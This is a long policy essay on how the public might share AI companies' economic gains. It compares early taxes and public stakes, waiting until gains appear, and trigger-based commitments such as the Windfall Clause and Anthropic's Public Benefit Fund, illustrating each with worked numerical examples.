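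Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two rivals each have an even chance of winning a race. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each. If each rival values every tenfold increase in resources equally, going from 1 unit to 10,000 is worth four such increases. An even chance of winning is then worth two, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The agreement gives each rival 50 times that amount.

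In the same calculation, the stronger side would demand more as the outcome becomes clearer. With a 92% chance of winning, it is roughly indifferent between racing and taking 5,000. At 95%, it would insist on at least 6,300, while the other side would accept anything above 1.6. The two could still reach an agreement, but the stronger side would gain little from it and could demand most of the resources.

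The rivals in Forethought's essay are the United States and China, though the essay extends the idea to companies and individuals. The idea is harder to apply to workers who own no AI shares. They can vote, but they have no chance of winning to trade away, because they already know they won't be the ones who get rich. Uncertainty among the owners could still help these workers, because an owner who might lose the race has less reason to fight a law that taxes the winner.

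By late 2026, the outcome was no longer very uncertain, since a handful of companies were well ahead. Investors can also insure themselves without a sharing law by buying shares in all of these companies. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this would protect everyone, because many promising companies are private and a new kind of asset may gain most of its value before people notice it.

The most serious problem is enforcement. A commenter on the reading guide expects everyone to support the common good principle until somebody gets ahead. Forethought likewise accepts that a rival who becomes confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to break the agreement. Because no higher authority can hold countries to a treaty, a national law, which a government can enforce against companies, is a better way to make this kind of bargain, provided that the government stays stronger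 than the company that wins.

### A good tax now or a worse one later

Amodei supports progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies, and thinks extreme inequality justifies them on moral grounds. His pragmatic argument to billionaires who disagree is that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

Suppose an owner has $100 billion and a well-designed early tax would take $10 billion of it. Without that tax, there is a one-in-four chance that angry voters later push through a crude tax that takes $60 billion. Otherwise the owner pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs the owner $15 billion on average, so the owner should support the early tax. This remains true as long as the chance of the crude tax is above one in six.

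But if the treasury collected the full $60 billion from the crude tax, the public could also expect $15 billion from waiting, and would do better to turn down the $10 billion early tax. Both sides gain from settling early only if the crude tax destroys wealth or they both dislike the gamble. For example, if businesses closed and owners moved abroad, the treasury might receive only $20 billion of the $60 billion the owner lost. The public would then expect $5 billion from waiting, and should take the $10 billion now.

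Crude demands have some precedent. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) cites the American Free Silver movement of the 1890s as a case where technological disruption led to calls for redistribution. The movement wanted the government to coin silver without limit, which would have raised prices and so reduced the real value of farmers' debts. But its presidential candidate, William Jennings Bryan, lost the election of 1896, and an owner who had refused to compromise would not have suffered for it.

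Amodei's argument is also hard to combine with Huang and Manning's. Huang and Manning expect voters to become too weak to tax the owners, whereas Amodei expects voters to be strong enough to tax them harshly. An owner who believes Huang and Manning can wait without fearing harsh taxes. The two arguments work together only if nobody is sure which forecast is right, because then voters who might lose power and owners who might face harsh taxes both have a reason to compromise.

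By May 2026, some owners did seem worried. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* describes billionaires developing their own plans to head off a populist revolt. Musk called for generous federal payments, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured giving people access to compute. Neither idea, as Axios describes it, includes a tax on the owners. OpenAI's policy blueprint went further, proposing a public wealth fund and taxes on returns from AI.

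Amodei also criticises "poorly designed wealth taxes" without saying what rate or tax base he would accept. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considers Amodei's essay sincere but also marketing for Anthropic. Kahn adds that the company had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028, so a tax on AI profits might have cost it nothing for several years.

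### Whether early stakes are cheap

A public stake in an AI company costs less before the company becomes valuable. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May (Quartz, 2026), which raised the value of a 5% stake from $19 billion to about $48 billion. In November, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), which made a 5% stake worth $75 billion.

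The February price looks like a bargain only in hindsight, because investors had already considered the possibility of enormous profits when they agreed on it. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $3.8 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Leaving aside interest and any reward for taking risks, a fair price today is $380 billion. A government that pays $19 billion for 5% receives $190 billion if the company succeeds and loses its $19 billion if the company fails, so on average it breaks even. The government can expect a bargain only if it believes it can predict AI's success better than investors can.

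Share prices can also fall while a government is deciding whether to buy. In the weeks before Anthropic's IPO, some people suggested a valuation of $2 trillion. The company then set a price range during a sell-off in AI shares, valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. A government that had agreed to buy 5% at the higher valuation would have paid $100 billion for shares soon worth at most $70 billion.

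The better reason to buy is insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood argue, because the shares would pay most if AI took over people's work. Share prices mostly reflect what a payout is worth to people who would do well out of an AI boom anyway, since the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels. The same payout is worth more to someone whose wages have disappeared. A government could therefore pay the full market price and still make its citizens better off, even if the shares earned only an ordinary return.

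Later share issues reduce the public's percentage, which is called dilution. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, so the new investors received 6.7% of the company and everyone else's percentage fell accordingly (Anthropic, 2026). In the November sale, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026). Those shares made up a little over 4% of the company at the final price.

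| 2026 | Valuation | Value of a new 5% stake | What remains of a 5% stake bought in February | Value of that older stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $19 billion | 5% | $19 billion |
| May | $965 billion | $48 billion | 4.7% | $45 billion |
| November | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | 4.5% | $67 billion |

These figures account only for the two share sales. Shares issued to employees or to holders of the company's convertible notes would reduce the percentage further. Dilution leaves the public with a smaller part of any later profits, though it doesn't make the older stake less valuable if new investors pay a fair price, because their money goes into the company. A public fund has to keep buying shares to maintain its percentage. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and took part in the next two funding rounds, in February and May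 2026, as Darasha reports for the financial news site Zawya.

A legislature could also require companies to issue shares to a public fund without payment. The timing of the law would then affect who bears the cost. If it passes early, later investors know about the public's stake and pay less for their shares, so the loss falls on the founders and first investors. If it passes after a public sale, it takes value from people who have just paid full price, possibly through their pension funds. An early law therefore creates fewer opponents, and this advantage doesn't depend on the government valuing the companies better than the market does.

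### Whether an early law would survive

In their Collective Intelligence Project essay, Huang and Manning warn that the owners of transformative AI might overturn, circumvent or ignore a promise to share their profits. This is their strongest argument against later redistribution, but it also counts against early laws, because the owners could treat a tax passed in 2027 the same way.

An early law does have one advantage, which is that stopping a law is usually easier than repealing one. In the United States, a new tax normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so its opponents only have to win over one of them. To repeal an existing tax, they normally have to win over all three. Suppose the owners have the same chance of controlling each, and that these chances are independent:

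| Owners' chance of controlling each | Chance that a late law passes | Chance that an early law survives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 97% |
| 60% | 6% | 78% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27% |

On these assumptions, passing a law early helps most when the owners have substantial but not complete power. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the same money and party can influence all three at once. If the owners always controlled all three or none, an early law would be no more likely to survive than a late law would be to pass. Owners can also weaken a tax without getting it repealed, for instance by persuading Congress to cut the tax authority's budget.

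Supporters of universal basic capital expect the beneficiaries to defend it, because a repeal would take away something citizens can see in their own accounts. Alaska's yearly payments from its oil fund are the usual example of a benefit that voters protect. Gardels wants the shares to go into personal accounts so that they never belong to the state, and thinks this could appeal to populists on the right as well as to Democrats. In one plan he describes, large companies would contribute shares worth 2% of their value each year, and every adult who votes would receive an account that they couldn't withdraw from for at least 20 years. He expects such contributions to become as normal for companies as paying into Social Security.

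This defence depends on how much people receive. At November's price, 5% of Anthropic comes to about $220 per American, which few people would organise to protect, particularly if they had to wait 20 years for it. The stake would have to cover many more companies, or a much larger part of each, before most voters noticed its loss. The defence also depends on elections still deciding what the government does, which Huang and Manning fear may change.

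If the ownership stakes did become large, the new shareholders would have a reason to protect the companies' profits as well as their own accounts. Some might oppose a higher tax on AI, even one that would pay them more than it cost them. Broad ownership could therefore protect the public's first share of the gains but make a larger share harder to win.

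## The case for waiting until the gains appear

People who would wait think a government gives up little by passing no new sharing law today. It already taxes profits, and it can raise the rate in any year it has the votes. Once the gains appear, it will know who earned the money, and companies will already have paid for the chips and buildings. This assumes the government will still be able to make the owners pay.

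### What existing taxes already collect

The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives the public something like a 21% stake in every profitable company. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, call this an implicit ownership position. The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) calls it an efficient way to share in companies' success, because the government doesn't have to pick winners or risk taxpayers' money on shares. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, expect existing taxes on profits, capital gains and property to capture any unusually high returns from AI.

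The tax is most like a stake when companies can deduct the full cost of equipment as soon as they buy it, as American companies generally can. If a profitable company spends $100 million on chips, the deduction saves it $21 million in tax. If the chips bring in $105 million a year later, a normal return of 5%, the company pays about $22 million in tax, which only repays the treasury with interest. If they bring in $300 million, it pays $63 million. The extra $41 million is 21% of everything the company earned above the normal return.

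In theory, then, such a tax falls only on economic rents. Korinek and Lockwood add that this requires that companies not also deduct interest and that the government treat losses as generously as gains. American law doesn't fully meet either condition. A company without profits gets a deduction to use in later years instead of a refund.

Low tax payments during a building boom therefore do not prove that the tax has failed. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, objects that tax preferences help to fund the AI boom while the boom contributes little revenue. But a government that shares the costs at the start and the profits later would also collect little in the early years. It is harder to know how much it will collect once the companies make profits.

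American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026). Taxed at the 21% corporate rate, that increase would bring in about $250 billion. The treasury will get less because companies deduct their investments and reduce their tax in other ways, which is why CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, puts the effective rate far below 21%. Corporate taxes made up only about 6% of federal revenue in the first part of the 2026 fiscal year, compared with 52% for individual income taxes, according to Fortune (2026).

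Income that moves from wages to profits is taxed at a lower rate unless shareholders also pay tax when the profits reach them. The top federal rate on wages is 37%, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Out of $100 of profit, the corporate tax takes $21. If the rest is paid out as dividends, the top dividend rate of 20% takes about $16 more, which brings the total to about $37. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) rejects the idea that the tax code treats capital more gently than labour. But owners can often delay or avoid the second tax. Technology companies pay out very little in dividends, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, and an owner who holds the shares until death can pass on the gain untaxed.

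Forecasts suggest that present tax rates would capture some of the gains but not nearly enough to transform the budget. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue by 2030 if AI greatly speeds up growth, and less if the growth goes mainly to capital. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues model, productivity grows a percentage point faster each year for 30 years, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Federal debt would then rise from 101% of GDP to about 126%, instead of the 175% now projected. According to Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, debt would end below today's level if the government taxed those capital gains and profits at ordinary rates.

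Existing taxes may be the right tools even though their present rates are too low. A legislature could raise the corporate rate, or end the rule that lets heirs escape tax on gains made before they inherited, without creating a separate AI tax. Gordon and Patel favour this approach but don't want to wait, because government debt is already a problem.

### Nobody knows yet what to tax

A tax specifically on AI needs a definition of AI, and governments don't have a good one. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the centre-right policy institute American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

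A well-defined tax could still fall on the wrong thing. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of chips and robots to earn nearly everything, while Wossnig expects the owners of AI models to earn lasting profits. Lautz and colleagues cite research finding that inventors usually keep little of the benefit from a new technology, because most of it spreads to the rest of the economy. The Economist observes that electricity transformed society, but a public fund that held only electric utilities would have done badly.

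It is also hard to tell how large the gains are. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and invests in some of them, and those companies use the money to buy its chips. Prospect warns that this makes real growth hard to distinguish from money moving between balance sheets.

Economists say that waiting has option value when it lets people choose with better information. Suppose a legislature can tax either chips or AI software, and the profits are equally likely to end up in either one. The right tax would raise $100 billion a year and the wrong one $10 billion. If the legislature chooses now and can't switch later, it can expect to raise $55 billion a year. If it waits until the answer is clear, it can raise $100 billion a year, provided that it can still pass the law. Waiting is better as long as the chance of passing the law later is above 55%.

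The result changes if the legislature can amend the early law. Assume that amending a law later is exactly as hard as passing a new one, and that nobody repeals a law that turned out to be right:

| Chance of passing or amending a law later | Early law that nobody can amend | Early law that can change | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $55 billion | $95.5 billion | $90 billion |
| 50% | $55 billion | $77.5 billion | $50 billion |

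An early law that can be changed later does better than waiting in both rows, because half the time it is right from the start. Uncertainty about the tax base therefore justifies waiting only if the early law would also be hard to correct or would do damage before it was corrected.

Some laws are harder to correct than others. A narrow majority in Congress can change a tax rate, but Dynan and colleagues expect larger political and legal obstacles to acquiring or giving up ownership stakes. Huang and Manning prefer ownership partly because it lasts, but that durability also makes a stake in the wrong companies costly. This objection applies much less to a general profit tax or a fund that tracks the whole stock market. The Economist's *How to share the AI windfall* (2026) explains that the winners automatically become a larger part of such a fund.

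### Taxing an industry that is still building

Goldman Sachs expects a few large American cloud companies alone to spend $581 billion on capital in 2026, according to Lautz and colleagues. A tax that makes this investment less profitable could reduce the wealth available to share later. For example, if AI capital would otherwise grow by 30% a year, a tax that cut its growth to 25% would leave about a third less of it after ten years.

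Some taxes do more damage than one would expect from their rates. For example, a 4% tax on a data centre's gross receipts applies to its total sales, before any costs are deducted. If the data centre sells $100 million of computing and spends $90 million, the $4 million tax takes 40% of its profit. If it spends $98 million, the tax is twice its profit.

Lautz and colleagues also examine a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would stop many AI data centres from deducting equipment costs immediately. They estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, with yearly revenue falling from $6.9 billion in 2027 to below zero by 2034 because companies would take the same deductions later. After allowing for a smaller economy, they put the ten-year total at $18.2 billion.

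By their own figures, however, the bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run, so the wider harm looks small. That estimate comes from a model of an ordinary economy, and the loss could be larger if AI made growth much faster. Some supporters of AI taxes would welcome slower investment because it gives society more time to adjust. But Gordon and Patel explain that a tax that slows AI sharply can't be expected to raise much money, because it leaves less AI to tax.

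### Why a surprise works only once

A tax introduced after a company has built a data centre can't discourage the company from building it. This makes late taxes attractive, but it also gives investors a reason to worry about them in advance. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can choose the best policy at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had committed to a policy in advance. Economists call this the time-consistency problem. The paper uses patents as one example. Once somebody has invented a product, the public gains if everyone may copy it, but few people would invent products if they expected the government to cancel their patents.

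Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, applied the idea to taxes on capital. The government in the model cares only about its citizens' welfare but still has a reason to mislead them. It wants to promise low taxes on capital so that people save. Once they have saved, taxing capital does no further harm, while taxing wages discourages work, so the government wants to break its promise. Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, notes that the conflict disappears in Fischer's model if the government uses only taxes that don't distort anyone's choices.

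A two-period example shows the size of the temptation. In the first period, investors decide whether to spend $100 million on a data centre. In the second, it pays them $130 million before tax. They could instead buy bonds that pay $110 million. The tax applies to everything the data centre pays out:

| Tax that investors expect | Tax the government charges | What investors do | What investors receive | Revenue |
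|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Build | $117 million | $13 million |
| 50% | 50% | Buy bonds | $110 million | $0 |
| 10% | 50% | Build | $65 million | $65 million |

The surprise tax raises five times as much as the promised one, and the data centre still exists. But investors who have lost half their money will expect to lose it again, and next time they will buy bonds. If the government could have repeated the original bargain more than five times, it loses money overall by breaking its word. Growth increases the loss. If each new round of investment would have been ten times the size of the last, the government is worse off after the second round.

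A capital levy imposed after the gains appear works best as a surprise, but publicly recommending this approach warns owners that a levy may come. Korinek and Lockwood note that much public finance research excludes such levies as impractical, because of the time-consistency problem and because owners can call them expropriation.

The same arithmetic gives investors a reason to want an early law. Suppose there is no tax on the data centre yet, but investors fear a later 50% levy. If they put the chance of that levy above 31%, they buy bonds. If the legislature instead passed a fixed 10% tax, and investors believed the next legislature wouldn't add the 50% levy on top, they would keep $117 million by building, and the government would collect $13 million. In that case, passing a tax would increase investment.

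There is little sign that fear of a levy held back investment in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the major AI companies months before investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The investors presumably thought he was unlikely to get it. Cameron expects the companies would be worth far less if the government did seize half of them.

Supporters of late levies can fairly reply that transformative AI might pay much more than investors needed to expect. If the data centre paid $1 billion instead of $130 million, investors would build it even if they knew they would lose half. But they usually have to decide before they know the payout. If they have a one-in-eight chance of $1 billion and otherwise get nothing, their expected payout is $125 million, which beats the bonds. A 50% levy on success cuts that to $62.5 million, so they don't build. After a success, the $1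 billion looks like a windfall, but investors wouldn't have taken the risk without the chance of earning that much.

Because investors look ahead, a law passed now that takes effect later can also discourage some investment today. A tax that starts in 2035 hardly matters to someone who buys chips in 2027, since the chips will be nearly worthless by then. It matters more to someone who funds years of research hoping for profits in the late 2030s.

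### Which assets a company can't take away

A government's bargaining position can improve with time. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies. Before a company digs a mine, nobody knows how much ore it will find, and it can still go to another country, so the host government offers low taxes. Once the mine is working, the risk has passed and the company can't move its investment elsewhere. The government can then demand a larger share, and the company will stay as long as it earns more by operating the mine than by abandoning it.

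Data centres resemble mines in that a company can't move the building, the cooling system or the grid connection. Some American states have also become less generous since the centres arrived. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them. Ohio also requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule is meant to protect households from the cost of unused power lines, but it also makes leaving more expensive for companies.

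Chips give a government less hold over their owner, because they lose value so quickly. At the 18% a year that Wossnig assumes, a set of chips loses 63% of its value in five years. A mine may produce for decades, but a data centre's owner has to decide every few years whether to install new chips there or somewhere else. A government that raises its demands too far could be left with only the old equipment.

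A company cannot move a mine, but it can copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, to another country over the internet, perhaps within hours. If a government seized the data centre, it would hold buildings and ageing chips, while the company could keep selling the model from elsewhere.

But the company still needs chips to run its model. If chips and power stay scarce, as Growiec and colleagues expect, the countries that host data centres have considerable leverage, which grows as companies build more data centres. If chips are plentiful and good models are scarce, as Wossnig assumes, the company keeps most of the leverage. Vernon's theory therefore supports waiting only in the first case, and nobody yet knows which case will hold.

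Even in the scenario that is better for governments, a company's bargaining position would strengthen after it invested, rather than weaken, if the government came to depend on its AI for work such as running the army or collecting taxes. Mining companies seldom did such work for their host governments.

### Whether a late government would have enough time

Tax law can move faster than most legislation. In the United States, budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a tax bill by simple majority, while opponents can hold up most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to proceed. Companies already know how to file taxes and the government knows how to audit them, so Faivre and Cen expect a new tax could start quickly.

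Recognising the problem and agreeing on an answer may take the most time. Dynan and colleagues cite the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports that cost many American factory workers their jobs. Much of the policy debate came only after the damage to those workers and their towns was deeply entrenched. The Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on sharing AI's gains, warns in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that countries that wait for proof of mass job losses may be left with only drastic measures, such as printing money, capital controls or default.

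Defenders of waiting can answer that profits are much easier to see than the effects of trade on a town, because companies publish accounts every quarter. A short delay also costs the treasury little when profits are growing fast. If AI profits grow tenfold in a year, a tax that starts a year late misses revenue equal to only a tenth of what it collects in its first year. Until the new revenue arrived, families who had lost their wages would need help from the existing safety net or aid funded by borrowing.

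Waiting might also make a law easier to pass. Few Americans had lost their jobs to AI by late 2026, so few had a pressing reason to vote for a tax on it. If millions lose their wages, many more will have one. This argument holds only if their votes still decide what the government does, which Huang and Manning doubt. Dynan and colleagues see the same danger in their harshest scenario, where waiting for definite evidence might rule out some policies altogether because the owners had become too influential.

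Option value favours acting early. A government that taxes too soon loses some investment but can usually cut the tax, whereas one that waits until it can no longer collect cannot undo the mistake. Defenders of waiting therefore need to be fairly confident that the state will keep its power to tax, and their arguments about information and investment do not establish that.

Lawmakers who wait could reduce the risk by preparing the tax system before the gains arrive. Korinek and Lockwood would strengthen the systems for collecting consumption taxes now, since these taxes can still reach past gains when owners spend them. But the United States has no national consumption tax, as *How to share the AI windfall* points out, so Congress would have to create one during the upheaval. It could instead introduce the tax soon at a very low rate. This would require an early law, but Congress could still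 wait until the gains appear to decide how much to collect.

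## The case for commitments made now that take effect only if gains are large

A third group would have companies or legislatures agree now on how much to share, with the agreement taking effect only once a trigger is met, such as a level of profit. If AI's gains are small, the agreement costs very little. If AI makes somebody extraordinarily rich, the public already has a claim and doesn't have to win a vote against the new owners. Companies also pay little or nothing while they are still building, which addresses one of the main objections to early taxes. But whoever makes the promise has to keep it later, when it costs far more.

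### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal of this kind, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), suggests that AI companies commit by contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become far larger than any company has earned before. *FHI Report*, an online discussion of the proposal, traces the idea back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Any organisation that might earn such profits could sign, including a university or a state, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies because these lead AI development. The other party to the contract is a "distributor", which receives the money and spends it to benefit humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the distributor should pay equal amounts to each country or to each person, and whether the public should elect the people who run it.

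The contract measures a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output, because a fixed dollar threshold would no longer identify unusually large profits if AI made the economy much larger. In a world economy 50 times as large as today's, a profit of $1 trillion would be the same share of output as $20 billion is now.

The donation rises with profit, as income tax rises with income. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, which is roughly its present level:

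| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Because each rate applies only to the profit within its band, a company always keeps more by earning more. If it instead owed a fifth of its whole profit on reaching $1.2 trillion, earning the last dollar would cost it $240 billion, so it would keep its profit just below that threshold.

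The 1% band is there to make the contract easier to enforce, because a company that has made small payments for years can't easily tell a court that it never meant to be bound. It also gives the distributor practice at spending money before the sums become enormous.

### What the schedule would collect

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would earn $2.4 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total, about $251 billion, is 10.5% of its profit, or about $30 for every person on Earth.

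Anthropic would owe nothing today. Nolan reports that the company had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and even its revenue, which was running at less than $70 billion a year, was well below the first threshold.

The amount owed under the schedule also depends heavily on how many companies share the gains. Suppose AI companies together earn $3 trillion a year. If one company earns all of it, that company owes about $371 billion. If six companies earn $500 billion each, each owes $3.8 billion, for a total of only $23 billion, even though workers would have lost just as much income. The clause is a precaution against a single winner. A legislature worried about labour's falling share of income would need a much lower threshold or a measure that covered the whole industry.

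In the *FHI Report* discussion, a former equity analyst objects that the clause would discourage investment. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a corporate tax of about 25% and a donation of 50%. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. In the lower band where the donation rate is 20%, the same project would return 11%. The proposal's defender concedes that the clause would discourage some innovation but argues that the benefits probably outweigh this.

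### Why directors could sign it

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may give the company's money to charity only if the gift serves the company's interests and is reasonable in size. To judge what is reasonable, Delaware courts have used the tax-deduction limit for gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. A company that earned 2% of world output would already owe more than that limit under the clause.

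O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, shortly after investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

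"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. It discounts future payments by 10% a year, multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, and puts the present cost at $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.

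This argument has weakened since 2020 because the windfall has become more likely. By the same method, signing would cost about $106 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion with a 10% chance of earning 2% of world output every year, starting in ten years. That is 7% of the company's value, and its shareholders could reasonably ask what they were getting in return. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company that expects a windfall has more to lose by signing.

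Some AI companies have since gained more legal freedom to sign such commitments. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could defend a costly promise as part of that purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company would have to show that it was good for business.

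Signing might also be good for business. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to attract staff and customers and to make governments less likely to tax the company harshly or seize it. They cite Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had made.

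However, if the clause does persuade governments not to raise taxes, the public may lose out. On a profit of $500 billion, the clause would raise $3.8 billion, while one extra percentage point of corporate tax would raise $5 billion. If the clause prevented even that small an increase, the treasury would lose more than the distributor gained, and the distributor would have to spread its money over the whole world.

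### Whether companies would join and stay

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, uses game theory to study which companies would sign such a clause. In the model, companies race to build transformative AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. The clause makes winning less valuable, so a company gives up less by being careful.

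A simplified, invented version shows why a selfish company might want this. Two equally good companies each have a business worth 60, and the winner of the race gains another 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. If only one rushes, it is certain to win. Any rushing brings a 25% chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. The table shows what a company can expect, ignoring any satisfaction it takes in the donation:

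| | No clause | Clause that takes half the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 110 | 85 |
| It rushes while its rival is careful | 120 | 82.5 |
| Both rush | 82.5 | 63.75 |

Without the clause, each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each expects a payoff of 82.5. With the clause, a company that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, and each expects 85. Both gain slightly from signing, even though the winner gives away half the prize. If the chance of disaster is 30% instead of 25%, the gain rises from 2.5 to 8.

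Bova and colleagues likewise find that companies benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions and join more often when the race is more dangerous. They also find that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. This is more encouraging than Forethought's calculation, in which a rival who is pulling ahead demands most of the resources. The results differ because a leader in a dangerous race still wants the others to slow down.

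But this reason for staying ends when the race does. In the invented example, by the time the winner owes 50, it has already benefited from its rival's caution and would be better off keeping the money. The model therefore helps explain why companies might sign, but it would take a court, or something else they couldn't ignore, to make them pay.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, shortly before its public share sale, Anthropic announced a commitment that resembles the clause in some ways. Subject to stockholder approval, it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board could add another 2%, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might donate large sums to charities or pay particular groups directly, and the announcement gives workers affected by AI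 as an example of the need.

How large the stake could become depends on how one counts the 50% steps. If every step is 50% of the baseline, a fourfold increase, which is a rise of 300%, contains six steps. If each step is instead 50% of the value the last one reached, it contains only three, because three steps multiply the baseline by about 3.4 and a fourth would take it past 5 times the baseline.

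| Company's value compared with the baseline | Largest stake, steps measured from the baseline | Largest stake, compounded steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 4 times | 17% | 11% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

The announcement's wording fits the first method slightly better, but that method would give the fund the entire company after about a 25-fold increase, which Anthropic's investors presumably don't expect. The two methods differ widely even at four times the baseline. If the baseline were the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic went public, the company would then be worth $6 trillion, making a 17% stake worth about $1 trillion and an 11% stake $660 billion. If the board chose to add nothing, the fund's original 5% would be worth $300 billion.

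Anthropic's plan deals with several weaknesses of a profit-based clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested either basing the obligation on a company's market value, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders, or paying it in shares. The plan does both. A company that runs at a loss can still hand over shares, and the first 5% doesn't depend on a trigger. Alongside the plan, Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that these commitments and the fund together cover about 20% of Anthropic's shares.

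It is much less clear who could make Anthropic keep the promise. Under the Windfall Clause, an independent distributor could sue for its money. Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is unlikely to sue Anthropic. State attorneys general can act to protect a charity's assets, but Anthropic chose not to make the fund a charity because it wanted more flexibility. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

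Delaware law gives members of the public no right to sue a public benefit corporation for failing to benefit them. Shareholders can sue if they hold enough shares, which for a listed company means at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But they would be suing to reduce their own share of the profits. A board that refused to add the extra 2% also would not have broken a promise, because the addition is at its discretion.

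The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, are best placed to insist on the extra shares. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the existing trustees choose new trustees, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. The trustees could therefore replace a majority of the board if it stopped adding to the fund. But the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

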